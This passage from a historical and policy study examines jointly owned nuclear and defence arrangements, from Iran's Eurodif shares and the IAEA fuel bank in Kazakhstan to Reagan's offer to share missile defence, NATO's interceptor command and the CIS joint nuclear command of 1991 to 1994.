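France controlled the Eurodif plant without a majority of the shares, because it had the site, the staff and the technology. FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a report that gives France 28 per cent, Italy 25 per cent, and Belgium and Spain 11 per cent each. The remaining 25 per cent belonged to Sofidif, a company in which France held 60 per cent and Iran 40 per cent. France thus had 43 per cent in all and Iran 10 per cent.

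### Iran's shares after 1979

The Shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to help build the plant. The loan entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the output, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. In 1979, the year the plant opened, revolutionaries overthrew the Shah. Ayatollah Khomeini's government had little interest in nuclear power at first, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying.

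Iran then claimed repayment of its loan with interest, and the French companies claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. The companies tried to collect from the loan itself, and *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021) reports a French case of April 1982 on whether creditors could freeze France's repayments to Iran. The two governments agreed in late 1986 to arbitration, and France repaid $330 million, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987). At the time, groups allied with Iran were holding French hostages in Lebanon.

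By then Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power. In July 1991 its foreign minister came to Paris to sign a settlement, but the signing fell through. French newspapers reported that he had asked for enriched uranium at the last moment (Los Angeles Times, *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*). The settlement that followed at the end of the year gave Iran $1.6 billion in all, but no fuel. France refused to deliver any, saying that the supply contract had expired in 1990, and Eurodif never sent Iran any uranium. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later explained that under the 1991 agreements Iran kept its 40 per cent of Sofidif but had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium.

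Iranian officials have cited this ever since as proof that they can't depend on foreign fuel, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. Iran broke the contract first, and in 1991 it had no working power reactor to put the fuel in. It had also cancelled two French reactors in April 1979, and World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* notes that the French used the components at Gravelines, on their own coast. Iran therefore lost no electricity because of the refusal. But the refusal did show that a government can remain a shareholder for decades after losing its right to the product. Iran went on to build its own enrichment plant, and its first centrifuges were based on the Dutch designs that Khan had taken.

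### Attempts to make joint ownership general

India's 1974 nuclear test made governments worry about how many countries would build enrichment or plutonium plants. From 1975 to 1977, the IAEA studied regional fuel centres that groups of countries would own together. President Carter then launched a much larger study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which involved dozens of governments between 1977 and 1980. It found no technical arrangement that would make the fuel cycle safe from misuse. It found some merit in multinational plants, but no government offered to hand over a plant. A later committee on guarantees of fuel supply gave up in 1987 without reaching agreement.

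The idea returned after Khan's network came to light. In February 2005 a group of experts convened by Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, reported on five approaches. Governments could back ordinary long-term contracts, or the agency could guarantee supplies, perhaps with a fuel bank. Countries could take foreign partners into their existing plants, or build new plants jointly. If nuclear power grew greatly, they might put the whole fuel cycle under regional or wider control. All five were voluntary, and governments have acted most on the guarantees, which required nobody to give up a plant. Many countries without enrichment plants suspected that the other approaches would make permanent the division between countries allowed to enrich uranium and those allowed only to buy it.

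Russia tried something close to the Eurodif model. In 2007 Russia and Kazakhstan founded the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, next to an existing Russian plant. Armenia and Ukraine joined later. Russia has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, which entitles them to enrichment services but gives them no access to the centrifuges. Russia also keeps 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk for countries whose supplies fail, and the IAEA takes title only when it calls for a delivery. Ukraine's share was of little use after Russia invaded in 2022 and Ukraine stopped buying Russian fuel.

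### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The agency's own bank is at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA's Board authorised it in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it in July 2011, according to Frontline's *Nuclear Energy*. An American charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gave $50 million towards it, and several governments and the European Union provided most of the rest. The fuel arrived in October and December 2019. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA says is typically enough for the first core of one large reactor or for three later reloads, while the world has more than 400 reactors.

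A country that wants some of it has to meet conditions that the Board set in advance:

- an exceptional disruption has cut off the supply to its power station, and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government;
- it has a safeguards agreement covering all its peaceful nuclear work;
- the agency's latest annual review found no diversion of material there, and the Board has no open dispute with it over safeguards.

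The Director General decides whether a request qualifies and keeps the Board informed (IAEA, 2017), so the members do not vote on each case. The buyer pays the market price.

These rules keep politics out of the decision fairly well, but they exclude the hardest cases. A country in a long quarrel with the great powers over its nuclear programme is the most likely to lose its suppliers and the least likely to have a clean record with the Board. Iran, for example, has been ineligible to use the bank since it opened.

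The IAEA's ownership of this uranium means more than Euratom's ownership of its members' fuel, because the IAEA can sell the uranium. But Kazakhstan stores it, in a bank that the IAEA describes as "owned and controlled by the IAEA but operated by Kazakhstan", under Kazakh safety and security law. Kazakhstan has no direct access to the ocean, so the agency had to sign transit agreements with Russia and China to move the fuel in and out, AKIpress (2019) reported. Kazakhstan, Russia or China could therefore hold up a delivery. None of them would gain much by seizing the stock, because Russia and China have all the uranium they need and Kazakhstan has no plant to enrich it further.

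No country had requested fuel from the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank when The Astana Times published *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. Because the bank is a form of insurance, the lack of requests is a sign that the commercial market has worked, not that the bank has failed. But it is hard to name a country that has dropped plans for enrichment because the bank exists.

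| Arrangement | Title | Custody | Who runs it | Who can get fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | Joint companies, with equal rights for three countries | Host of each plant | Joint companies, under a committee of governments | Customers in the three countries, and others if all three governments agree |
| Eurodif | Joint company | France | French operator | Partners, in proportion to their stakes |
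| Angarsk | Russia keeps the plant, and partners hold shares in a separate centre | Russia | Russian operator | Partners, through the centre |
| IAEA fuel bank | IAEA | Kazakhstan | Ulba plant | Any member that meets the Board's conditions |

### A consortium with Iran

In 2005 and 2006 Russia suggested a joint enrichment venture with Iran on Russian soil, while Iran's president invited foreign partners into plants in Iran. The 2025 talks between Iran and the United States ran into the same disagreement over where the enrichment should take place.

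On 11 May 2025 the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, proposed a uranium enrichment consortium of Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with a possible American role, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. The Express Tribune's *Iran proposes partnership with UAE, KSA to enrich uranium* (2025), citing the *Guardian*, reported that Tehran regarded this as a concession because its neighbours would become stakeholders and see its technology. It was unclear whether the neighbours wanted to take part, and Israel Hayom (2025) pointed out that the Emirates' nuclear agreement with Washington forbids them to enrich.

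At the end of May 2025 the United States sent Iran a written offer that included a regional enrichment consortium, an idea taken from Oman. The United States wanted the consortium's plant to be outside Iran, according to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025). In the meantime, the offer would let Iran continue enriching uranium at home, to about 3 per cent and only above ground. Fassihi, Sanger and Swan (2025), in *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*, described this as an interim step towards ending Iranian enrichment. An Iranian official told Barak Ravid of Axios that a consortium in Iran might be worth considering, but one outside the country was "certainly doomed to fail".

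Some of those involved proposed compromise sites. Omani and Saudi officials proposed a plant in the Gulf alongside Iran, Middle East Eye reported. An Iranian member of parliament understood the American idea as a plant on an island under US control, in which Iran would have a stake but would not enrich uranium at home. Choosing an island settles little by itself, because the state that owns it would control access to the plant.

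Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed its main enrichment sites nine days later. By the time talks resumed in early 2026, UN sanctions on Iran were back in force. Reports from February 2026 differ on whether a regional consortium was under discussion. Four Iranian officials described a plan to suspend most nuclear work for three to five years and then join one, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*. But Iranian sources told the *Guardian* that nobody had raised a consortium, according to VietNamNet's *Đề xuất bất ngờ của Iran về làm giàu uranium*. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

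In April, the deputy speaker of Iran's parliament said that the United States had backed out of a smaller version of the idea, in which a consortium of Iran, the United States and Saudi Arabia was to dilute 450 kilograms of enriched uranium inside Iran (Iran International, *Iran accepted uranium dilution, but US backed out, MP says*, 2026). In June, the United States and Iran reached a memorandum that called for Iran at least to dilute its stock, but it soon fell apart over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

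Later drafts seem to have dropped joint ownership. Business Standard's *US-Iran draft proposes uranium transfer, reopening Hormuz within 7 days* lists points from an October draft, which include sending the uranium stock abroad or diluting it, with China as a possible guarantor, but no consortium. Weiss (2026) recounts in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* that a Saudi channel reported in November that Washington would accept enrichment to 3.67 per cent in Iran itself. Within a week Iran's foreign ministry said it had held no recent nuclear talks. On 1 December Qatar was still trying to revive negotiations after months of deadlock, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Nobody has started building a consortium plant, and the governments never agreed on a host country.

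### When the host can close the gate

Iran's Eurodif shares kept some value after 1979. Iran recovered its loan with interest and still had seats on Sofidif's board in 2006, according to the Sunday Herald's *Iran has shares in French nuclear facility*. But France could repay the loan without giving up any control of the plant, and even the repayment took twelve years.

A share in Urenco is a more secure source of enriched uranium than a share in Eurodif because Urenco's partners could manage without one another. If Britain shut its plant at Capenhurst, the Dutch and the Germans would still have two plants and the knowledge to build more. This independence also makes Urenco a poor model for countries that distrust one another. Each partner could make bomb material if it decided to, and a similar stake would give the same ability to Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince said in 2018 that his country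 would match an Iranian bomb. Eurodif avoids this risk but leaves its shareholders dependent on the host country. Dividing the shares differently would not help, because a partner needs its own centrifuges to be independent of the host, and those centrifuges can also make bomb material.

A shareholder with power stations does not need to enrich uranium, though. It needs only enough fuel to last until it finds another seller. A country with one large reactor could keep three reloads in its own warehouse, as much as the Kazakh bank holds, and would have at least three years to find another supplier if it were cut off. It would need an enrichment plant to turn that stock into a bomb. If it had hidden centrifuges, it could make one faster than by starting from ore, so inspectors would have to watch the rest of the country as well as the warehouse. Finished fuel rods would be safer to store than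 uranium gas, because the country would have to take them apart and convert the uranium before enriching it further.

Finding another seller of enrichment has been fairly easy in normal times. The Laka Foundation's *URENCO 1970‒2020* (2020) describes large overcapacity in the market. But sanctions can close the whole market to one country, and a government that expects them will value its own plant more than any share in somebody else's.

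Partners can also try to make the host depend on them by keeping centrifuge manufacture or uranium supply in other countries. France did not depend on Iran in this way in 1991. Such pressure works slowly, because good centrifuges run for many years and a host could stockpile uranium before starting a dispute.

A plant in Iran would lack even that, because Iran makes its own centrifuges and mines some uranium. The foreign owners would mainly gain a warning. Their engineers would see any attempt to enrich beyond the agreed level, and expelling them would be as clear a signal as the interference with international plants that the consultants of 1946 had in mind, though Iran would keep the machines. A share in a plant outside Iran would leave Iran in the same position as its share in Eurodif did, unless it also had a store of fuel at home. Iran's one nuclear power station, at Bushehr, already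 runs on Russian fuel, so a store would do little for its present needs. It would address the grievance of 1991 but not the claim to a right to enrich, which has been the main dispute between Tehran and Washington.

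## Proposals to share missile defence

A missile interceptor seems easier to share than a uranium plant, because a partner who seized it could not use it to bomb a city. President Reagan emphasised this difference. In March 1983 he announced research into a defence meant to make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called Star Wars, studied interceptors, lasers and sensors, many for use in space.

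Reagan also offered to share the results with the Soviet Union. In an election debate in October 1984, the journalist Marvin Kalb asked how anyone could take the offer seriously from a president who so distrusted Moscow. Reagan replied, "Why not?", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He imagined telling the Soviet leaders "We'll even give it to you" and asking them in return to help rid the world of nuclear weapons. Later in the debate he said he would not give them something "that could turn around and be used against us".

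The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was also a legal obstacle. It let each superpower defend only a small area, with at most 100 interceptors, and barred both from transferring such systems to other states. Sharing SDI would therefore have required a new agreement, which Reagan offered when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Iceland.

### Reykjavik, October 1986

On the afternoon of 11 October, Reagan told Gorbachev that the United States would sign a treaty to share the benefits of missile defence if both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. He recalled that after the war his country had offered to put its nuclear weapons under international control when it could have "dictated to the whole world". Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously. According to the State Department record, he pointed out that the United States would not sell the Soviet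 Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", and said that sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution, and it would not happen". Reagan answered that he would give up the missile defence project himself if he thought others would not benefit. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

Reagan returned to the subject the next morning, saying that the United States would share its research out of self-interest, because a technology available to everyone would threaten no one, according to the State Department minutes. At the last session, that afternoon, he promised that the defence would be available to the Soviet side "if it wants it", according to the department's record.

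Reagan never said exactly what he would share. At different times he spoke of sharing the "benefits" of missile defence, the fruits of research and the defence itself. Sharing the benefits might have meant only an American promise to shoot down a missile heading for Moscow. Sharing research would have helped the Soviet Union build its own defence, but it would also have shown Soviet engineers which decoys could fool American sensors. Reagan's condition that both sides first eliminate their missiles reduced this danger, though a government that later cheated would still know how to get its missiles through.

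Gorbachev's objections also covered the period before the missiles were gone. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and each warhead that arrives destroys one on the ground. Only side A has a defence, which stops four out of five warheads. If A fires 900 first, B has 100 left to fire back, and 20 arrive. If B fires all 1,000 first, 200 arrive. A mediocre defence is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first, as Soviet leaders feared.

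If B has the same defence, only 180 of A's 900 warheads get through. B keeps 820 warheads, and 164 of those reach A. Sharing addresses the Soviet fear, but only if both sides get their defences at about the same time. Reagan promised to share the technology once the research had succeeded, by which time the United States would already have it. The Soviet Union would have had to trust the United States to hand it over, just as the Baruch Plan had asked it to open its mines while the Americans kept their bombs.

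The Reykjavik meeting broke down over testing. Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and both were ready to promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. Gorbachev wanted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) confined to the laboratory during those ten years, and Reagan refused. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, the Soviet record, Gorbachev says he would sign within two minutes if Reagan gave up testing in space. If Gorbachev had believed Reagan's offer to share SDI, he would have had less reason to care where the Americans tested.

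Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, find no contradictions between the American and Soviet records. They think the public would have overwhelmingly supported a deal if Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's offer to share missile defence, but they also expect a "firestorm" of opposition from the American military and foreign policy establishment. The opposition seems the stronger force, because the Senate would have had to approve a sharing treaty, and the United States and its allies still kept a joint list of technology they would not sell to communist countries. Gorbachev's aide Georgy Arbatov told the American negotiators that their proposals required "an exceptional level of trust".

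### The Global Protection System

In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush cut SDI back to a defence against limited strikes of up to 200 warheads. On 31 January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, President Boris Yeltsin proposed to the UN Security Council a missile defence for the world community. He suggested redirecting SDI to that purpose and using technology from Russia's arms industry, which was rapidly losing orders. Russia would have contributed to the system as well as benefited from it, so the proposal, unlike Reagan's, did not depend on American generosity.

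Bush and Yeltsin took up the idea in Washington on 17 June. In the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Joint United States-Russian Statement on a Global Protection System* (1992), they agreed to develop "a concept" for such a system with allies and other interested states. A high-level group was to explore

- sharing early warning information through a warning centre;
- cooperating with other states on defence technologies and capabilities;
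- the legal basis, including changes to existing treaties.

The statement does not specify who would own the interceptors or who could fire them. Bush put Dennis Ross in charge of the American side of the group, which he said would meet in Moscow within 30 days, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1992). The group issued joint statements on 14 July and 22 September, which Leonard and Routh list among their documents in *Military Affairs*. It divided its work among the concept of a shared defence, technology and the spread of missiles. The Americans wanted to relax the ABM Treaty so that they could deploy more interceptors, but many Russians regarded the treaty as their main protection against a larger American defence.

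Bush lost the election that November. In 1993 the Clinton administration closed the SDI office, concentrated on defending troops against shorter-range missiles and reaffirmed the ABM Treaty, and the talks lapsed. The talks had lasted less than a year, so they are poor evidence of whether Russia and the United States could have agreed on a joint system. One research project continued, in which the two countries planned to build a pair of satellites to watch for missile launches, but the United States cancelled it in 2004.

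### The warning centre in Moscow

A warning centre was the most modest of the group's tasks, and a false alarm soon gave the two governments a reason to want one. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and officers activated the briefcase from which Yeltsin could authorise a nuclear response. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

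In 1998 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share warnings of missile launches. The two countries tried this sooner than planned because nobody was sure how military computers would handle the change of date to 2000. For some weeks around New Year, Russian and American officers watched launch data together at an air force base in Colorado.

On 4 June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a permanent centre in Moscow, to be staffed day and night by officers from both countries. Washington File's *Joint Clinton-Putin Statement on Strategic Stability* (2000), issued the same day, called the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction "a dangerous and growing threat". Each country would have kept its own satellites and radars and sent the centre processed reports rather than raw data. Either could therefore have withheld a report, but the other would still have had its own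 sensors and been no worse off than before.

The centre never opened. The governments quarrelled over whether Russia could tax the American equipment and who would be liable for accidents, and neither cared enough to settle the dispute. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised in 2009 to revive the project, with no result.

### Sectors or two linked systems

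After leaving the treaty, the United States planned interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to defend against Iran. Putin objected and in June 2007 offered joint use of a radar that Russia rented in Azerbaijan. The Americans were interested in data from the radar but would not accept it as a substitute for their own sites. Obama replaced the plan in 2009 with shorter-range interceptors on ships and on land, and in November 2010 NATO decided at its Lisbon summit to defend all its European territory against missiles.

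At the summit, Medvedev proposed a joint system divided into sectors. Russia would shoot down missiles that crossed its sector on their way to NATO countries, and NATO would do the same for Russia. NATO proposed two separate systems that would exchange data, with one joint centre to combine warnings and another to coordinate plans.

A missile fired from Iran at Estonia would spend most of its flight over Russia, so under the Russian proposal Russian crews would have had to shoot it down. If Russia and NATO had fallen out, or if a Russian officer had hesitated, Estonia would have had no defence. NATO's members had promised to defend one another, and its secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, said the alliance could not hand that duty to an outsider. Under NATO's proposal, each side would have lost the other's data in a quarrel but kept its own interceptors.

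Russia reasonably feared that NATO's interceptors, which it would neither own nor help to command, might one day be good enough to stop its missiles. It asked for a legally binding guarantee that NATO would not aim the system at Russia, but the United States refused to accept legal limits on its defences. NATO and Russia rehearsed cooperation in computer exercises, the last in 2012. NATO suspended practical cooperation in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

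### How long there is to decide

Someone would have to order a jointly owned defence to fire. The time that person has to decide can be estimated as the time until the last moment an interceptor could usefully hit the missile, minus the interceptor's flight time and the time sensors need to work out where the missile is going. The figures below are rounded illustrations, since real ones depend on the missile and the position of the defences.

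| Case | Last useful moment to hit | Interceptor's flight | Finding and tracking | Left for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile with a 3,000 km range, hit in space | 12 minutes after launch | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Intercontinental missile, hit in space | 24 minutes after launch | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Intercontinental missile, hit from orbit while its engine burns | 3 minutes after launch | 1 minute 40 seconds | 50 seconds | 30 seconds |

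The shorter-range missile, roughly one fired from Iran at central Europe, lands about 15 minutes after launch. Satellites can detect its exhaust within a minute or so, but nobody can predict where it will fall until the engine has stopped and radars have tracked it for a while, at about minute 6. The interceptor must launch by minute 8.

NATO has 32 members, and its council decides by consensus. If every ambassador were already on the line and took ten seconds to say yes, the vote would take 5 minutes and 20 seconds. The missile would be out of reach within two minutes. With an intercontinental missile, the vote would end with 40 seconds to spare, provided that no ambassador asked a question or called home for instructions. An interceptor in orbit would allow only about 30 seconds for the decision, enough for three ambassadors to vote.

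Commanders plan to fire two interceptors at once because the defenders have too little time to fire one and then vote on another if it misses. In the 3,000-kilometre case, the first would have to launch at minute 4 for its result to be known by minute 8, and at minute 4 nobody yet knows where the missile is going.

### How NATO commands its defence

NATO governments, acting through the North Atlantic Council, approve the alliance's missile defence plans, rules for firing and priorities for what to protect in advance, and a military commander applies them when a missile is in the air. Command runs from the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who has always been an American, to the alliance's air command at Ramstein in Germany, where officers can order an interception without asking the Council. NATO declared a first, interim version of this defence in 2012 and has since enlarged it.

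Governments can leave the firing of interceptors to rules because a mistake with an interceptor usually does much less harm than a mistake with a nuclear missile. If the commander fires at a harmless object, the alliance loses interceptors worth more than $10 million each, and debris may fall somewhere unwelcome. The members of the proposed Multilateral Force could not have left a nuclear launch to rules, because a mistaken launch would have started the war that the force was meant to prevent.

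Allocating the interceptors is harder. The American site at Deveselu in Romania can hold 24, enough to engage 12 missiles if two are fired at each. If 15 missiles arrive, some city goes undefended, so the governments have to agree in peacetime which targets matter most, and each has reason to rank its own capital highly.

NATO owns very little of its missile defence hardware. Its members jointly pay for the command network, but the main interceptors for defence against longer-range missiles are American. They are based at Deveselu in Romania, at Redzikowo in Poland, and on American destroyers that operate from Spain. American crews also run the radar at Kürecik in Turkey. Turkey accepted that radar in 2011 on the understanding that it would serve NATO and that its data would not go to Israel. Turkey could close the site, or the United States could move its ships elsewhere, without consulting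 the other members.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Turkey's defence ministry said that NATO defences in the eastern Mediterranean had shot down an Iranian missile heading for Turkish airspace. Such a flight lasts only minutes, so the Council could not have met in that time.

### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 President Trump ordered the defence department to design a shield for the United States against missiles of every kind, including Russian and Chinese ones. The project, soon renamed Golden Dome, is to include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines are still burning. In May Trump chose a design that he said would cost $175 billion and put General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force in charge of building it.

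A separate section of the order calls for a review of how to cooperate more closely with allies on technology and operations, protect their territory better and supply them with American defences faster. The order gives allies no share of ownership and no part in the decision to fire. Trump has treated participation largely as something to sell. He said in May 2025 that Canada could join for $61 billion, or for nothing if it became the 51st American state.

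Canada already shares more with the United States in this field than almost any other country. Since 1958 the two have run a joint air defence command, now called NORAD, which also warns of missile attack. It has an American commander and a Canadian deputy. But Canada decided in 2005 not to take part in American missile defence, so Canadian officers can help detect an attack but have no say in whether the United States tries to intercept it. In 2017 the senior Canadian officer at NORAD, Pierre St-Amand, told a parliamentary committee that American policy was not to defend Canada against missile attack. Paying to join might change that policy, but unless Canada also got a say in the rules for interception, its defence would still depend on an American decision.

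The dispute over Greenland was about territory. In January 2026 Trump wrote that the United States needed the island because it was "vital" to Golden Dome. The United States has had a missile warning radar there for decades under an agreement with Denmark, and Denmark was willing to discuss further arrangements. Trump's demand suggests that he did not think an ally's permission gave the United States secure enough control.

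As with the Multilateral Force's ships at sea, no host country could seize interceptors in orbit, but this would give more power to whoever commands them. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth in about 90 minutes, so a fleet that always has an interceptor near North Korea must also pass over other countries, including Russia and China. The fleet could also threaten foreign satellites. In 2008 a US Navy ship used a missile-defence interceptor to destroy a failing American satellite. In May 2025 Russia and China condemned Golden Dome as deeply destabilising, much as Gorbachev had objected to SDI.

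The United States would own the whole fleet. Northern Command, which defends American territory, already controls the long-range interceptors in Alaska and California and would be the natural choice to command the new ones. But its commander would have half a minute to decide, and so could do little more than approve the rules in advance and let computers apply them.

### Data, technology, interceptors and authority to fire

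Proposals to "share missile defence" have meant four different things, and governments have been much readier to share some than others.

| What is shared | Among allies | Between Russia and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warning data | Permanent, in NORAD and NATO | A few weeks around New Year 2000 |
| Technology | Yes, in joint development | Small research projects |
| Interceptors | Sold or lent, but not jointly owned | Never |
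| Authority to fire | Rules agreed by NATO's members and applied by its commanders | Never |

Data is the easiest to share because the giver keeps a copy and can stop sending it at any time. Technology is harder to take back, so partners attach conditions. The United States helped Israel develop the Arrow 3 interceptor, and Israel needed American consent to sell it to Germany in 2023. Japan and the United States jointly developed one of the US Navy's interceptors.

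NATO has come closest to joint ownership with a fleet of radar planes that detect other aircraft and are used only for surveillance. It has owned the fleet since the 1980s. The planes are registered in Luxembourg, based in Germany and flown by crews of mixed nationality. The arrangement resembles the Multilateral Force without the missiles, and it has had one of the problems that critics predicted for mixed crews. In 2011 Germany opposed the bombing of Libya and withdrew its airmen from the planes over the Mediterranean, and the other members' crews flew the missions without them.

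## The former Soviet arsenal under joint command, 1991 to 1994

In December 1991 four former Soviet republics agreed on a temporary rule for deciding together whether to use nuclear weapons, whereas NATO's members never settled who could order the missile fleet they proposed in the 1960s to fire. The republics had little choice, because the Soviet Union was breaking up and weapons from its arsenal of roughly 30,000 warheads already stood on their territory. During the failed coup of August 1991, nobody outside Moscow could be sure who controlled the warheads. Blair (1992), an American specialist who had once served as a missile launch officer, wrote that the country had looked like "fertile ground for nuclear anarchy".

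Tactical weapons, meant for short ranges, were scattered widely. Strategic weapons, which could reach other continents, remained in four of the new states. The warhead totals below are approximate because sources count bomber weapons differently.

| State | Strategic missiles and bombers | Strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Most of the land-based missiles, all the missile submarines and the remaining bombers | More than 7,000 |
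| Ukraine | 130 SS-19 missiles with six warheads each, 46 SS-24 missiles with ten each, and 44 bombers | About 1,900 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 SS-18 missiles with ten warheads each, and about 40 bombers | About 1,400 |
| Belarus | 81 mobile SS-25 missiles with one warhead each | About 80 |

Ukraine also had 2,883 tactical weapons on its territory, according to *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017). Its territory therefore held more nuclear weapons than Britain, France and China had combined.

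### Who had to agree and who had to be consulted

The leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus dissolved the Soviet Union on 8 December 1991 and founded the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS). They promised to keep "joint control over nuclear weapons" and left the procedure to a later agreement. On 21 December, at Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan, the leaders of eleven former republics gave command of the armed forces to Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the last Soviet defence minister. The four states with strategic weapons signed a separate nuclear agreement.

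Article 4 of that agreement, as printed in the Council of Europe's *Agreements establishing the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1994), let the Russian president decide on the weapons' use "with the consent of the Heads of the participating States". The summary at the front of the collection omits this condition, stating only that the Russian president would decide.

The Alma-Ata clause applied until nuclear weapons had left Belarus and Ukraine, but did not mention those in Kazakhstan. The Kazakh president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, told reporters that a separate agreement would settle the question of his country's weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Won't Launch 1st Strike, 4 States Pledge*. The Alma-Ata agreement was also to take effect only after all four states had ratified it.

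A second agreement, signed in Minsk on 30 December, closed both gaps. It took effect at once and covered all the nuclear weapons of the former Soviet Union until their complete elimination. The Russian president would decide on their use, but he needed the agreement of the heads of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. He also had to consult the heads of the other seven member states, though he was free to ignore their advice.

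Read literally, the consent requirement gave Ukraine a veto over Russian submarines in the Arctic, which no Russian government was likely to respect in a war. The agreement also set no time limit for a reply, although a missile from a submarine in the Atlantic might have taken only a quarter of an hour to hit Moscow, and it did not cover a president who could not be reached. A host state would lose its rights under the agreement, including the veto, once the weapons had left its territory.

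In a commentary reproduced in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*, American officials later wrote that Russia's duty to seek another state's agreement did not give that state "control" of nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three other states could therefore have a say in the use of the arsenal and still join that treaty as countries without nuclear weapons.

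### The briefcase and the telephone

Shaposhnikov formally answered to all the heads of state, but he and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, held the authority to launch. A special telephone line connected the four presidents with Shaposhnikov so that they could decide together. Of the four, only Yeltsin had the briefcase that let a national leader unlock the launch system, using a physical key and a six-digit code. The other three relied on the telephone and could join a decision only if somebody in Moscow called them.

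Yeltsin may not have intended to consult the other republics' leaders before a nuclear strike. In January 1992 Nazarbayev told the French foreign minister that Yeltsin had issued a secret decree allowing him to order one in an emergency without consulting anyone. The claim rests on the Kazakh minutes of that meeting, and Sinovets and Budjeryn treat it only as an allegation.

Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted a device that would let him block a launch. He asked at a press conference why Ukrainians should suffer retaliation for a decision not made in Ukraine. In April 1992 his advisers discussed the idea with Yakiv Aizenberg, who ran the Kharkiv firm that designed guidance systems for Soviet missiles. Aizenberg said engineers could not build a "blocking button" into the command system unless Russia agreed. A week later the Ukrainian parliament, the Rada, still ordered work on technical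 means of preventing launches.

Kravchuk eventually shared a code word with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine. Mikhtyuk was not supposed to carry out a launch order from Moscow unless Kravchuk gave him the code by word of mouth. *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a discussion of Mariana Budjeryn's book on Ukrainian disarmament, includes two accounts of this arrangement. Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, recalls Ukrainian officials saying that no missile in Ukraine would fly without an order from Kravchuk, while Budjeryn had written that he had only a "procedural veto". She replies that both describe the same spoken code, which depended entirely on Mikhtyuk's loyalty.

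Western specialists have described Soviet equipment that could send a launch command straight to the silos, bypassing the crews. If it worked in Ukraine, the missiles could have launched even if Mikhtyuk had stayed loyal and refused the order. The code applied only to the missiles in Ukraine, although the Minsk agreement covered the whole arsenal. Russia could have fired thousands of other warheads, and an enemy striking back would probably have aimed at the Ukrainian silos whether or not they were empty.

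The written right of consent could still shape behaviour in peacetime by giving Kravchuk grounds to complain, a reason to demand procedures and something to bargain with. But the governments had written it for the moment of launch, when Ukraine would depend on Yeltsin's willingness to call or on one officer's willingness to disobey. The dual-key missiles of 1958 had physically required an ally's consent, since the host country's officer had to turn a key, but the CIS never built a control of this kind.

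### Who paid and guarded

Ukraine increasingly controlled the troops and the land. On 5 April 1992 Kravchuk claimed "administrative" control over the strategic forces in the country, which covered everything except launching the weapons. Ukraine thus supplied and paid some 30,000 missile troops whose launch orders would come from Moscow.

Accounts differ on when the nuclear forces in Ukraine changed their allegiance. Ukrainian officials told the Americans in 1993 that all forces in the country except the Black Sea Fleet had sworn loyalty to Ukraine in 1992. According to Budjeryn's book, the senior missile commanders did not take the oath until February 1994. The date matters because Kravchuk's veto depended on the commanders' loyalty.

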